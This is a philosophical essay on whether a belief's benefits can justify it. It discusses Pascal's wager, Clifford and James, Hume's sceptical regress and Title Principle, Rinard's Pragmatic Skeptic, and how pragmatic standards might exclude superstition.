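# Can the Benefits of a Belief Justify It Without Licensing Self-Undermining or Superstitious Reasoning?

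## What it means to justify a belief by its benefits

Pragmatic justification is the justification of a belief, or of a method of forming beliefs, by the benefits of holding or using it. Epistemic justification concerns whether a belief is true or well supported. A falling barometer gives a gardener evidence that it will rain. If a patient expects her operation to succeed because the expectation lets her sleep, her reason is a benefit of the belief, and she would sleep just as well if the operation were going to fail. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether such a benefit can justify a belief. Critics mostly object that it would justify far too much, including self-defeating reasoning and beliefs with nothing to recommend them except that they comfort or frighten.

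Epistemic justification is different from truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of a physicist in the late 1700s who understood Newton's arguments, and so had good reason to believe a theory that Einstein later showed to be wrong. Someone who relies on a horoscope to conclude that the sky is blue has no such reason, even though the belief is true. Evidence is a reason to think that a belief is true, whereas a benefit is a reason to want to hold it.

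A bribe is the clearest example of a benefit that gives someone an excellent reason to want a belief but no reason to think it true. Quanbeck and Worsnip, in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, discuss an offer of $1,000,000 for believing that 2+2=5. Some philosophers conclude that the money is only a reason to bring the belief about, say by taking a drug, since nobody can believe something just because they are paid to.

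Those who count benefits as reasons for belief disagree about what role evidence still has. Quanbeck and Worsnip borrow a classification from the philosopher Selim Berker. "Austere" pragmatists hold that only practical reasons have real authority over belief, so that the rules of evidence bind people roughly as the rules of chess do. "Interactionists" weigh practical and epistemic reasons together, while "separatists" accept both but deny that anyone can weigh one against the other. An austere pragmatist cannot answer a critic by appealing to the authority of evidence, because on her view evidence has no authority of its own. Papineau (2013) holds a similar view in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, where he argues that valid prescriptions about what to believe all come from general considerations of value, such as moral or personal value.

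Pragmatic encroachment is a different view, on which the stakes change how much evidence a belief needs. Suppose a traveller in Boston overhears that the next train stops at Foxboro. If she is going on holiday and hardly cares where it stops, the remark seems enough to justify believing it. If her career depends on reaching Foxboro, many people judge that the remark isn't enough. The higher stakes raise the amount of evidence she needs, but they are neither evidence about the train nor a separate reason for or against the belief.

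### Pascal, Clifford and James

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal made the most famous argument for believing something because of its benefits in *Pensées* (1670). He held that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that everyone has to bet one way or the other, so we should compare what each bet could win or lose. The standard modern reconstruction, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, starts from a probability *p* that God exists. Wagering for God brings an infinite reward if God exists and some finite result *f* if not. Its expected value is *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f*, which is infinite for any *p* above zero. Wagering against God brings finite results either way, so its expected value is finite. The calculation does not make God's existence any likelier. Pascal also knew that a doubter cannot believe just by deciding to, so he told the doubter to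 act as believers act, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief followed.

The English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford denied that anyone may believe something for its benefits without sufficient evidence. His essay "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) opens with a shipowner who overcomes his doubts about his ship's seaworthiness and sends it out full of emigrants, who drown. Clifford concluded that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for every one" to believe on insufficient evidence. Yet he defended this rule partly by its benefits, because he thought that people who believe without evidence harm society by making it credulous. Weber (2024), in *An argument for moral evidentialism*, defends a slightly restricted version of Clifford's rule on different grounds. He argues that one must not assert what the evidence doesn't suggest, and that one should not believe what one must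 not assert.

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1897), agreed with Clifford that people should wait for the evidence when nothing forces a decision, as in nearly all scientific questions. He claimed a right to believe ahead of the evidence only when the question cannot be settled on intellectual grounds and the option is live (each hypothesis strikes the person as a real possibility), forced (there is no way of not choosing) and momentous (for example, the chance is unique or the choice is irreversible). His main argument was that gaining truth and avoiding error are separate aims. Someone who avoids every falsehood by believing nothing also misses every truth, and James saw no proof that being fooled by hope is much worse than being fooled by fear. He added that some beliefs help to make themselves true, as when trusting that someone likes you leads them to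 like you.

James also held a separate view about truth. In *On Pragmatism and the Will to Believe*, James describes the true as whatever proves itself good "in the way of belief". If truth were nothing more than that, a belief's benefits would already be a kind of evidence for it. The dispute over pragmatic justification assumes that benefits and evidence can differ. For example, whether Clifford's ship was sound did not depend on what its owner gained by thinking so.

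### What "it is useful" leaves open

A claim that some belief is useful can mean several things, and people who disagree about pragmatic justification are often assessing different ones.

Justifying a belief by its benefits can mean justifying the belief itself, the method that produced it, or the policy for choosing methods. Suppose a doctor believes that a patient has malaria. Her method, or inference pattern, is to match symptoms to past cases, and her policy might be to keep or drop methods according to how many patients recover. One of these may be justified when another is not. A lucky guess may save one patient, but a doctor who always guessed would kill many. *An inductive risk account of the ethics of belief* focuses on methods, and measures how responsible a believer is by how risky her strategies of inquiry are. Pascal's wager involves more than one level. Pascal recommends a way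 of living that lasts until death and fosters belief throughout, although his argument appears to concern a single belief. Someone who accepts it for the sake of one proposition therefore also acquires new habits for forming other beliefs.

We also run out of evidence for methods sooner than for beliefs. In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, van Inwagen recalls an argument that various philosophers have made against Clifford. On this argument, anyone who applies his rule strictly must keep asking for further evidence and will reach questions that seem to have no answer, such as what evidence there is that the senses are reliable or that the future will resemble the past. A pragmatic argument looks more attractive here than in the case of the bribe, because there may be no evidence for it to compete with.

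It also matters who benefits. The shipowner's belief comforted him, but his passengers were shipwrecked. A belief can also serve the public while doing little for the believer. In a dialogue by David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, the character Cleanthes defends the doctrine of an afterlife because it keeps people moral. The period over which benefits are counted matters just as much. A man who decides that the lump in his neck is harmless may feel calm for a month and lose twenty years of life. Pascal set the period at eternity, so no earthly loss could outweigh the reward. A pragmatist who leaves the period unstated can defend almost any belief by counting its effects only up to a convenient moment.

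The last ambiguity is about how a belief produces its benefit. *Usefulness* is the benefit a belief brings through the actions it guides, as when a walker who believes there is a stream to the north goes there and drinks. *Agreeableness* is the benefit of having the belief itself, such as comfort, hope or pleasure. The bribe for believing that 2+2=5 belongs with agreeableness, because the money comes from having the belief rather than from acting on it. Many beliefs bring both kinds of benefit; a climber's confidence may feel good and also steady her hands.

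A belief's usefulness depends on its truth in some cases but not all, so this dependence does not distinguish usefulness from agreeableness. The walker would have gone thirsty had she been wrong about the stream, but Cleanthes's believers behave well whether or not there is an afterlife, and that benefit comes entirely through action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* has separate terms for this difference. In a "dependent" pragmatic argument, the benefits arrive only if the belief is true, and in an "independent" one they arrive either way. Pascal's infinite reward is dependent, since the believer receives it only if God exists. His closing promise, that the believer will become honest, grateful and a sincere friend, is independent because it can be fulfilled even if God does not exist.

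Some beliefs that seem useful are unnecessary. In an example from Internet Infidels, a website with essays on religion and unbelief, a castaway lights a fire on the beach in the hope of rescue. She has good reason to light it even if she believes only that someone on a ship might see the smoke, not that someone will. If people can get the whole benefit by acting on a chance, that benefit doesn't justify the stronger belief.

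### Self-undermining and superstition

A belief or method is self-undermining if, once applied to itself, it gives a reason to abandon it. This can happen in three ways.

Someone may adopt a method and then find that, by its standards, the reasoning that led her to it was bad. Pascal's advice comes close to this. His doubter begins with a cool calculation, then is told to cure his doubt with masses and holy water, which will, in W. F. Trotter's translation, "deaden your acuteness". The doubter objects that this is just what he is afraid of, and Pascal asks what he has to lose. Once the doubter has come to believe out of habit and devotion, he may well think a gambler's calculation a shabby reason for faith. James remarked that if we were in God's place we would probably enjoy refusing such believers their reward. The more famous case is Hume's dilemma about reason, which seems to destroy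 all belief when applied to itself.

A person's belief can also imply that she would do better to hold a different one. Suppose a forecaster has a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) of 0.7 that it will rain, and must pay one dollar for every hundredth by which her credence differs from the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. By her own estimate, she has a 70% chance of losing $30 and a 30% chance of losing $70, so her expected loss is $42. If she were certain of rain, she would have only a 30% chance of losing $100, for an expected loss of $30. Her own credence therefore gives her a reason to become certain of rain, although she has learned nothing about the weather.

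A person may also lose a belief once she sees why she holds it. For example, a student feels sure she will pass an exam, and the feeling keeps her calm. Then she realizes that she would feel equally sure if she had not studied. She can no longer treat her confidence as evidence that she will pass, and if she loses that confidence, she will lose her calm too.

Evidentialists face this sort of charge too. James thought Clifford's rule expressed a private horror of being duped. If nothing else supports the rule, it forbids us to believe the rule itself. Clifford could answer by pointing to the harm credulity does, but then he would be defending a method by its benefits.

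Superstition is a different failing, in which someone accepts a connection in the world because of fear, comfort or coincidence, without evidence that would support it. Suppose a sailor remembers that a gull settled on the mast before two of his worst storms. He now stays in harbour whenever he sees one there, and he feels safe when the mast is bare. He has never counted the calm voyages that began with a gull, or the storms that came without one. His inference would be superstitious even if he turned out to be right by luck. Another sailor expects bad weather after a red sunrise. This is old lore, but it has some basis in latitudes where weather usually travels from west to east, because a red dawn there can mean that the clear air has already passed.

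If benefits are what count, he can offer some defense of his belief, because the bare mast calms him and the gull occasionally keeps him out of a gale. The test for a pragmatic standard is therefore whether it can exclude his reasoning, and reasoning that undermines itself, on its own terms, without requiring evidence that a belief is true. A pragmatist can still use evidence that a belief is *beneficial*, since nobody could apply her standard without it. She makes a concession only if she has to add that beliefs must also be true or probable, whatever their benefits.

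James fails this test, at least in the case of the gull. When he imagined his audience thinking of "some patent superstition", he replied that the right to believe covers only live options that the intellect cannot settle. The omen is a live option for the sailor, but he could settle the matter by keeping a log. So only James's second condition rules the omen out, and that condition is about evidence.

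Defenders of Pascal's wager have faced the same difficulty. Diderot observed that an imam could reason just as Pascal did, and a critic can invent any number of gods who promise infinite rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. George Schlesinger proposed that when the expected rewards are all infinite, one should bet on the most probable god, and Jeff Jordan would dismiss the more outlandish inventions because no tradition backs them. These may be good replies, but Schlesinger's depends on which god is more likely to exist, and Jordan's seems to as well, while the wager was supposed to depend little on that question.

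The same question arises for learned systems, which are programs that acquire their behaviour through training on data or reward instead of from hand-written rules. It arises because training that rewards results can strengthen whatever internal states produce those results, whether or not the states are accurate. A "belief" in such a program, in the functional sense, is a state that represents the world as being some way and guides what the program does. This use of the word doesn't imply that the program has or lacks experiences.

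## Reasoning that defeats itself, and Hume's practical way out

In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that ordinary careful reasoning undermines itself, because anyone who followed its rules to the end would have no beliefs left. He goes on reasoning anyway, and many readers have taken him to justify this by its benefits.

### The regress

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, Hume begins with mathematics, where doubt seems least warranted. The rules of a proof or a sum are certain, but the people who apply them make mistakes. A mathematician grows more confident in a new proof each time he runs through it, and again when his friends approve of it, so he cannot have been certain at the start. Merchants rely on the layout of their accounts as well as the accountant's skill. Confidence in a sum therefore ought to depend on how often the person doing it gets such sums right,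 which she can learn only from experience.

Suppose a clerk adds a long column and gets 4,312. She recalls that about one in ten of her long sums has turned out wrong, so she lowers her confidence in the total. But she estimated that figure from memory, and she has misjudged her own record before. By the rule she just followed, she should also allow for error in the estimate, and then for error in that allowance. Zahn (2025), in *Is Hume a Perspectivalist?*, calls this rule a "probabilistic control principle". It requires her to judge, for every inference, how reliable she is at inferences of that kind, and to adjust her credence accordingly. This includes the inferences she makes in applying the principle, so any stopping point would be arbitrary. Hume concluded that each check weakens the original belief a little, and that an endless series of checks must result in "a total extinction of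 belief and evidence".

Hume rejected the quick answer that the sceptic's argument refutes itself. According to that answer, if her reasoning is good, then reason has some authority after all, and if it is bad, it proves nothing. Hume replied that her argument relies on reason for its authority, so at first it has as much force as the reasoning it attacks, and then both lose force together until neither has any. Similarly, an auditor might discover from a firm's own records that the records are unreliable. That discovery casts doubt on his evidence for it, but it doesn't show that the records are sound.

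Hume did not think anyone had ever sincerely accepted the sceptical conclusion. He wrote that we can no more stop judging than stop breathing. He used the argument to support a theory of belief. If believing were purely a matter of thought, the regress would destroy every belief. But people who can find no error in the regress still go on believing, so he concluded that belief must be more like a feeling, an especially lively way of conceiving something. After the first check or two, the thinking becomes strained and the ideas grow too faint to have much effect on us. This psychological account explains why the clerk stops checking, but it leaves open whether she is right to stop.

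### Does the collapse follow?

Philosophers have criticized this argument harshly. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove, who called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, also attacked it, although he ultimately agreed that reason cannot defend reason.

The argument is weak because an endless series of doubts need not reduce assurance to zero. If the clerk starts with full assurance, counted as 1, and successive checks remove shares *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ and so on of whatever assurance remains, then after *n* checks she has (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)…(1 − *d*ₙ) left. If every check removes a tenth, ten checks leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and further checks bring her assurance ever closer to zero. But if the shares halve each time, starting with 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, every check still lowers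 her assurance, but it levels off near 0.81.

| Doubt at each check | After 5 checks | After 10 | After 100 | In the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 every time | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.05, 0.025, … (halving) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.1, 0.05, 0.033, … (0.1 divided by the number of the check) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0 |

Hume's premise was that "No finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated in infinitum", however small each decrease may be. The halving doubts are a counterexample. As long as each doubt is less than 1, the product falls to zero exactly when the doubts add up to an infinite total. The halving doubts add up to only 0.2, so they can never remove more than that. The doubts in the last row also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so the clerk's assurance falls towards zero too, though so slowly that she would still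 have nearly a quarter of it after a million checks.

So Hume needs an extra premise, for example that no check ever removes less than some fixed share. This premise has some support. The clerk can remember hundreds of sums but few occasions on which she estimated her own accuracy, and probably none on which she tested such an estimate, so her doubts might well stay large as her experience runs out. But a mistake about her accuracy could go in either direction. Suppose she puts her accuracy at 90%, then realizes that the true figure could equally well be 85% or 95%. The average is still 90%, so the new doubt has removed nothing. Being unsure of an estimate is a reason to lower it only if the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

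The product has to measure the share of the clerk's original support that survives, not her credence that the total is 4,312. If it measured her credence, a fall to zero would make her certain that the total is wrong, whereas Hume's sceptic ends up with no opinion.

Without the collapse, a weaker problem remains, because the clerk still has no principled place to stop, and if she claims that her doubts halve, that is one more fallible judgement. Boehm, in *Experimental Philosophy, Blind Submission, and Hume’s Other Sceptical Principles*, thinks that even this grants the sceptic too much. Hume elsewhere compares the imagination to a galley that keeps moving after the rowers have stopped. For example, a musician whose ear keeps improving comes to imagine a perfect octave, although no ear could ever confirm it. According to Boehm, the "and so on" in the regress is the same kind of coasting,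 which Hume called "false reason", and we cannot reason for long enough to find out what endless checking would do to a belief. The table supports her on this last point, because the halving doubts and the slowly shrinking ones both start with 0.1 and 0.05. Hume himself thought that the mind begins to strain after about two checks, so people could not tell from the checks they really make which series they were in.

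### The dangerous dilemma and the Title Principle

If Hume is right, we keep our beliefs only because long arguments tire us. In *Conclusion of this book*, he asks what policy a person should adopt once she has realized this. She could trust every suggestion of her imagination, including its tendency to make long arguments feel weak. But these suggestions contradict each other and lead to so many absurdities that she would become ashamed of her credulity. Or she could trust only the understanding, by which Hume means the general and well-established workings of the imagination, and dismiss the rest as trivial. But then she would also dismiss the tendency to find long arguments weak, which had protected her from the regress. Hume calls this a "very dangerous dilemma" and concludes that we can choose only between "a false reason and none at all".

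A compromise would be to adopt a general maxim against all refined or elaborate reasoning. Hume rejects it for three reasons. The maxim would end science and philosophy. It would also be arbitrary, since it relies on one odd feature of the imagination, and anyone who accepts that feature has no ground for refusing the others. Finally, it contradicts itself, because the argument for adopting it is as refined and elaborate as any, so anyone who obeyed the maxim would have to reject her reason for obeying it. Qu, in *Hume's Practically Epistemic Conclusions?*, points out that the charges of arbitrariness and self-contradiction would be irrelevant if Hume were only looking for a policy that works, so he must also want a justification for the policy.

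Hume sinks into despair and recovers through diversion rather than argument. He dines, plays backgammon and enjoys himself with his friends, and after three or four hours his speculations seem so cold and strained that he cannot bring himself to return to them. In the idle, irritable mood that follows, he states the rule that the Hume scholar Don Garrett later named the Title Principle: "Where reason is lively, and mixes itself with some propensity ..."

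The clerk's first check meets both conditions of the Title Principle. The reasoning is lively because it is easy to follow, and an inclination goes along with it because she wants the books to balance. The next check may meet them too. By the fifth, she is estimating the accuracy of an estimate of an estimate. She barely feels the force of the reasoning, and nothing she cares about motivates her to continue. Under the principle, she need not accept this reasoning, so she may stop even though she cannot point to a mistake in it.

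The principle rules out much less reasoning than the maxim against refined reasoning does. It lets an astronomer trust the result of a long calculation, because she finds the reasoning lively and wants to know how it comes out. Hume returned to philosophy on the same principle, because he was curious about morals, politics and the passions and hoped to make a name for himself by instructing mankind.

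It is less clear that the Title Principle avoids contradicting itself. Someone who adopts it because the regress would otherwise destroy her beliefs is relying on a remote and subtle argument. She might reply that the argument was lively when she accepted it, because it is easy to see that the checks would never end, even though making them would be exhausting. Boehm could not accept this reply, since on her reading nobody can learn anything about real reasoning by adding "and so on".

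Liveliness also changes with mood. At the worst point of his crisis, Hume reports that the contradictions in human reason have "heated my brain" and that he is ready to reject all belief. His sceptical reasoning was certainly lively then, and his melancholy also inclined him to scepticism. On the plain wording of the principle, that reasoning deserved his assent until his mood changed. The account Zahn proposes for Hume has a similar result. A belief is justified when a person in a philosophical or sceptical frame of mind would find it believable and the believer is in that frame of mind, so scepticism may be justified for as long as the mood lasts. Boehm avoids this by reading "lively" more narrowly. Reasoning about matters of fact counts as lively only if experience drives it, while passions such as curiosity merely sustain it. This gives the clerk a firm reason to stop whatever her mood.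 But the justification now depends mostly on experience, which is much closer to evidence than to a benefit.

### What kind of justification is this?

Kail (2016), in *Hume's ‘Manifest Contradictions’*, interprets the Title Principle as a claim about normative authority. On this reading, reasoning that is neither lively nor mixed with a propensity has no such authority. This leaves open what gives the principle its own authority.

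Several interpreters answer that the Title Principle is justified by its usefulness and agreeableness. Qu lays out the comparison this reading depends on. Someone who always assents to reason ends in extreme scepticism. Someone who never does, and follows her inclinations instead, tends towards superstition, which Hume thought dangerous. Someone who follows the Title Principle ends up doing philosophy, at least if she is curious and ambitious, and philosophy is pleasant and sometimes useful. On this reading, the benefits justify a policy for reasoning rather than each individual belief.

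In his moral philosophy, however, Hume counts a character trait as a virtue if it is useful or agreeable to its owner or to others. Qu objects that if the same qualities determine which beliefs are justified, it becomes hard to tell a justified belief from a virtuous one, and Hume insisted that being laudable is different from being reasonable. Qu considers separating the two by saying that moral evaluation applies to the dispositions that produce our sentiments, and epistemic evaluation to those that produce our beliefs. He thinks this fails, partly because the benefits Hume describes in this chapter come from curiosity and ambition, which are sentiments.

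Nathan Sasser avoids Qu's difficulty by denying that the benefits make any belief epistemically justified. On his purely practical reading, Hume is a sceptic about "core beliefs" and has only practical reasons for keeping them. These are the beliefs from the senses and from reasoning that daily life and science depend on. Sasser does allow them a provisional epistemic justification, since they come from permanent and irresistible workings of the mind, but sceptical arguments defeat it. The Title Principle adds no new epistemic justification, but it keeps us from pursuing those arguments.

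Charles Goldhaber finds the practical reading plausible but doubts that provisional justification works this way. If your neighbour's car is outside, you have a reason to think she is at home. You lose that reason if her roommate tells you that she took the train, but she might not have taken it. Sceptical arguments, by contrast, necessarily apply to a whole class of beliefs. If they succeed, Goldhaber says, we should conclude that core beliefs never had even a provisional justification. This seems right, because a person who stops thinking about an objection has not answered it.

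Goldhaber also questions whether the reasons for moderation are purely practical. Hume says philosophy aims at opinions which, if not true, might at least be "satisfactory to the human mind". Nobody finds total doubt satisfactory. If people reach philosophy's aim by limiting their sceptical reasoning, they have a philosophical reason to limit it as well as a practical one. Goldhaber would have liked Sasser to say more about how sceptical philosophy benefits anyone, and a justification that consists entirely of benefits does need such an account. Sasser could give up provisional justification without much loss, because he relied on the practical reasons in the end.

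A simpler objection to all these readings is that needing a principle does not entitle anyone to it, just as a bankrupt's need for a loan doesn't give him a right to one. If the only argument for the Title Principle is that we would be lost without it, the sceptic can grant that we would be lost and still doubt the principle.

One way to answer her is to deny that ordinary beliefs were in danger. Allison (2008), in *Custom and Reason in Hume*, reads the scepticism in this part of the *Treatise* as a "metascepticism" that leaves first-order beliefs intact. On that reading, the clerk's belief about her total was never threatened. This fits Hume's stated purpose in the regress, which was to show what sort of thing belief is, but it fits less well with his claim that the rules of logic require the extinction of all belief. Qu reports a different point, made by Garrett, that Hume comes to the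 right policy, the Title Principle, when his mood changes and not by reasoning about its justification. So Hume did not need to prove he was entitled to the principle before he could hold it. But this explains only how he came to hold it, and Qu adds that someone who has arrived at a policy should still confirm by reasoning that it is acceptable.

In *Value Beyond Truth-Value*, McCormick (2020) asks what entitles us to keep a belief, such as the belief in an external world, when it fails the tests that would normally make us give a belief up. She argues that truth and knowledge are valuable because they help people to flourish, so beliefs that our flourishing depends on can be valuable for the same reason. She borrows an example from Robert Nozick, who said he could not know that his children were not automata but would stake his life on it. If McCormick is right, a sceptic who appeals to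 the value of truth is already appealing to flourishing. Anyone who thinks that truth is worth having for its own sake will reject her account of why truth is valuable.

### Rinard's Pragmatic Skeptic

Hume believes that his friends exist while he plays backgammon with them, but he loses that belief when he returns to his study. In *Pragmatic Skepticism*, Rinard (2018) describes a Pragmatic Skeptic who need not go back and forth like this. She accepts that we lack good evidence for our ordinary beliefs. For instance, her experience of having hands does not favour her having hands over her being a handless brain in a vat, since both hypotheses predict that experience. But she also holds that all reasons for belief are practical, so she does not treat this lack of evidence as a reason to give up her ordinary beliefs. She goes on believing that water is safe and hemlock is poisonous, and relies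 on these beliefs when she is thirsty.

To change her mind, an opponent would have to show that she would be better off suspending judgement. Pointing out that she lacks evidence does not show this. She thinks she would be worse off. It would be depressing to wonder whether her family existed. She might also make less effort to help people who seemed to be suffering if she was unsure that they existed, and she would constantly have to fight her inclination to believe.

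Some of these benefits might come from merely acting as if one believed. The castaway in the previous section could light her fire without believing that rescue would come, and Rinard accepts that someone might find food and shelter by acting without belief. But acting as if your friends exist is little comfort if you really doubt that they do, so this part of Rinard's case rests on the belief being agreeable.

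Hume often says that we cannot help believing. Rinard's character doesn't use this as a defence, and Rinard argues that it would not settle the matter. Even if nobody can suspend judgement, we can ask whether we should if we could. Someone may see her beliefs as an affliction if she thinks she should, but can be at peace with them if she thinks she should not.

The Pragmatic Skeptic accepts that scepticism is true and denies that it matters for what she should believe. Hannon, in *Skepticism*, uses similar facts to argue for a bolder conclusion, that scepticism is implausible *because* it is impractical. He acknowledges that many philosophers think the bad consequences of scepticism have no bearing on its truth. Rinard need not dispute this, since she uses the consequences only to decide what to believe.

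### The circle

All these practical defences depend on claims about effects. To say that the clerk is better off for ending her checks, or that the Pragmatic Skeptic is better off for believing in her family, is to predict what would happen otherwise. Such predictions are causal inferences from past experience. But the sceptic doubted causal inference, so the defence seems to assume what it was supposed to support.

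Hume's appeal to agreeableness also relies on a prediction. A person can feel pleasure without predicting anything, and Hume did feel his curiosity, but he defended indulging it by saying that he would be "a loser in point of pleasure" if he tried to banish it.

Rinard replies that the Pragmatic Skeptic already has beliefs and is asking whether to give them up, which the sceptic has given her no practical reason to do. She may use those beliefs to answer her own question, because she isn't trying to persuade someone without beliefs to adopt some. Rinard adds that it is unreasonable to demand an argument that would convince the most consistent sceptic, since he doubts reasoning itself and would reject any argument. Rinard also distinguishes what people ought to believe given the facts from what they ought to believe given their other beliefs. If people are better off with ordinary beliefs,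 then given the facts they ought to have them, whether or not anyone can show this. We need causal inference only to find out whether people are better off.

This is a good reply, and it may be the best that a pragmatist can give without an argument that needs no forecast, such as a defence of induction as the best available bet. The Pragmatic Skeptic's check on herself is circular, but it is still informative because she could have failed it. The forecaster in the previous section failed a similar check on her credence, because by her own estimate she would lose less money by becoming certain of rain.

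The check is still easy to pass. Rinard discusses a teacher who had glowing evaluations last term and concluded that he was excellent. This term's evaluations are poor, and he admits that his evidence no longer supports the belief. He keeps it anyway, reasoning that since he *is* an excellent teacher, doubting it would only make him waste time trying to improve. Like the Pragmatic Skeptic, he relies on his belief to show that the belief is worth keeping.

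Rinard concedes that, given his other beliefs, the teacher ought to go on believing in his excellence. But she finds that his beliefs fit together less well than the Pragmatic Skeptic's. He trusts one set of evaluations and ignores the other for no reason, and he cannot explain how he came to be right about himself. The Pragmatic Skeptic believes that she has hands because she seems to see them, and she also believes that such appearances are generally reliable, so her beliefs have no such gap. The rest of us can press the teacher on the gap, and he may change his mind, since people usually find such tensions hard to live with.

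But he may not. He could decide that this term's students were unusually spiteful, and then his beliefs would fit together well enough. Rinard acknowledges that her grounds for objecting to him are contingent and depend on one's perspective, and that if tensions in his beliefs don't move him, we may have no reason to point them out. She also thinks that many religious and political outlooks support themselves in the same way, so people who hold them ought to keep them, given what they believe. The sailor who stays in harbour whenever a gull settles on his mast could likewise argue that his belief has probably saved his life, since he believes that gulls bring storms.

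## Hume's case for preferring philosophy to superstition

Two paragraphs after stating the Title Principle, Hume turns to superstition. He thinks hardly anyone can confine their thoughts to the subjects of everyday conversation. Since people will speculate about larger matters, they should choose the guide that is "safest and most agreeable". He recommends philosophy because, "generally speaking, the errors in religion are dangerous; those in philosophy only ridiculous." Superstition, he argues, grows out of popular opinion, takes a strong hold on the mind and often disturbs the way people live. Sound philosophy gives us only mild feelings, and bad philosophy is usually too cold and abstract to affect what anyone does.

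Hume compares what philosophy and superstition do to people's lives, as we would expect if he thought that benefits justify ways of forming beliefs. He does not claim here that philosophers are right more often than superstitious people. By "superstition" he usually meant a kind of religion. In an essay that Qu quotes, he traced it to weakness, fear and melancholy combined with ignorance, and Qu suggests that he had religious wars in mind. The sailor who stays in harbour because of a gull is a much milder case, but fear and ignorance lie behind his belief too. Hume also says he prefers philosophy to superstition "of every kind or denomination".

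### The usefulness-and-agreeableness reading

Páll Árdal, David Owen, Michael Ridge, Peter Kail and Miriam McCormick all read Hume as justifying beliefs, or policies for forming them, by how useful and agreeable they are to the believer and others. Karl Schafer defends the related view that good intellectual traits are those that tend to satisfy curiosity and ambition. According to Qu, Ridge emphasises how agreeable philosophy is to the philosopher, while McCormick emphasises its usefulness to society. *Ethics and Epistemology in Hume*, a critical study of attempts to rest reason on ethics, treats Ridge's account as the most developed.

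Ridge starts from Hume's moral philosophy, in which a character trait is a virtue if it meets at least one of four criteria. He reads Hume as applying all four in the conclusion to Book 1 of the *Treatise*.

| Criterion | What Hume says |
| --- | --- |
| Agreeable to oneself | Philosophy gives him pleasure, which he would lose by giving it up |
| Agreeable to others | In his despair everyone keeps at a distance and dreads the storm that beats on him |
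| Useful to oneself | Torturing his brain with subtleties is an "abuse of time" |
| Useful to others | Philosophy is safe, whereas superstition is dangerous |

Only the last row compares philosophy with superstition. Ridge takes the two middle rows to count against excessive scepticism, and the passage about the storm is awkward evidence even for that. Hume says there that people shun him because he has attacked the systems of the metaphysicians, logicians, mathematicians and theologians, so he would have had more company if he had shared his neighbours' superstitions.

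If a trait has to meet only one criterion, it can also pass very easily. An inquisitor's certainty meets the first criterion if he enjoys it. To exclude it, a defender of this reading has to weigh his enjoyment against the suffering of the people he burns, then compare the result with what he could have done instead.

Qu thinks this kind of comparison fits Hume's argument better than a checklist. In that argument, always assenting to reason leads to extreme scepticism, never assenting to it leads to superstition, and following the Title Principle leads to philosophy. Qu admits that nobody quite follows either of the first two policies. Sceptics keep some beliefs, and superstitious people reason about most things, though they may avoid reasoning where it matters, for example about whether a benevolent God would approve of a holy war.

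The Title Principle does best partly because curiosity already responds to benefits. Hume thought we enjoy discovering truths that take some talent to find, and that we first attend to them because they have some use. He also thought superstition makes people miserable as well as dangerous. In his later moral philosophy, he wrote that the "monkish virtues" of religious self-denial make people neither better company nor better able to enjoy themselves, and that they "stupify the understanding and harden the heart".

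Even so, Qu's three policies don't cover everyone. Plenty of people reason carefully about their health and money but rely on a comforting religion when they think about death, and it isn't obvious that they would be happier or more useful as philosophers. Hume himself made an exception for "many honest gentlemen" in England who rarely think beyond their domestic affairs and amusements, and he advised them to stay as they are.

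Other interpreters have looked for the justification in the naturalness of beliefs instead of their benefits. In Norman Kemp Smith's influential interpretation, Hume puts our basic beliefs beyond the reach of doubt by showing that they are natural and inevitable. Millican (2025), in *Hume, Naturalism and Scepticism*, argues that this general account of Hume is mistaken. Appealing to naturalness would also be little help against superstition, which Hume says "arises naturally and easily" from popular opinion. Since systematic scientific thinking is, as Millican remarks, far from natural to us, a standard of naturalness would favor superstition over science.

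### Does the Title Principle admit superstition?

Kenneth Winkler and Karánn Durland argue that the Title Principle cannot justify preferring philosophy to superstition. Under the principle, we ought to accept reasoning that is lively and mixes with an inclination, and superstitious reasoning often meets both conditions. Suppose a man misses Mass, hears thunder that night and concludes that God is angry with him. The inference is lively, and his fear inclines him to make it. If those are the only conditions, he ought to accept it.

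Qu replies that the principle applies only to *reason* that is lively. Superstition comes from fear and melancholy when people fail to reason, so the principle does not apply to it. He adds that reason mixes most readily with curiosity and ambition, because people who use their minds well make discoveries that encourage both.

The frightened man does seem to be reasoning, though badly. He infers a cause from an effect, as Hume thinks we all do. Qu therefore needs a sense of "reason" that excludes inferences like this man's. Don Garrett offers one by suggesting that lively reason means *considered* reason, and that superstition may fail because it breaks Hume's own rules for judging causes and effects. One of those rules requires a constant union between cause and effect. The man ought therefore to ask whether it also thunders on nights when he has been to Mass, just as the sailor ought to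 count his calm voyages.

A learned theologian is a harder case because he has read widely, argues carefully and enjoys both. Qu discusses a Catholic theologian of this sort, who first comes to believe out of fear and melancholy and later looks for arguments. Since the arguments did not produce the belief, Qu concludes that it still arises partly from a lack of reason.

That describes how the theologian came to his belief, but the Title Principle concerns whether to assent to the reasoning he is doing now. This reasoning is as lively as Hume's, and it comes with curiosity and ambition. We do not usually discount the evidence someone acquires later because of how their belief began. A chemist may have first believed in atoms because of a picture book, but her later evidence for them still counts. Some theologians also go through Qu's phases in the opposite order. A student raised without religion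 might follow an argument for God's existence out of curiosity, accept it, and only afterwards begin to fear hell.

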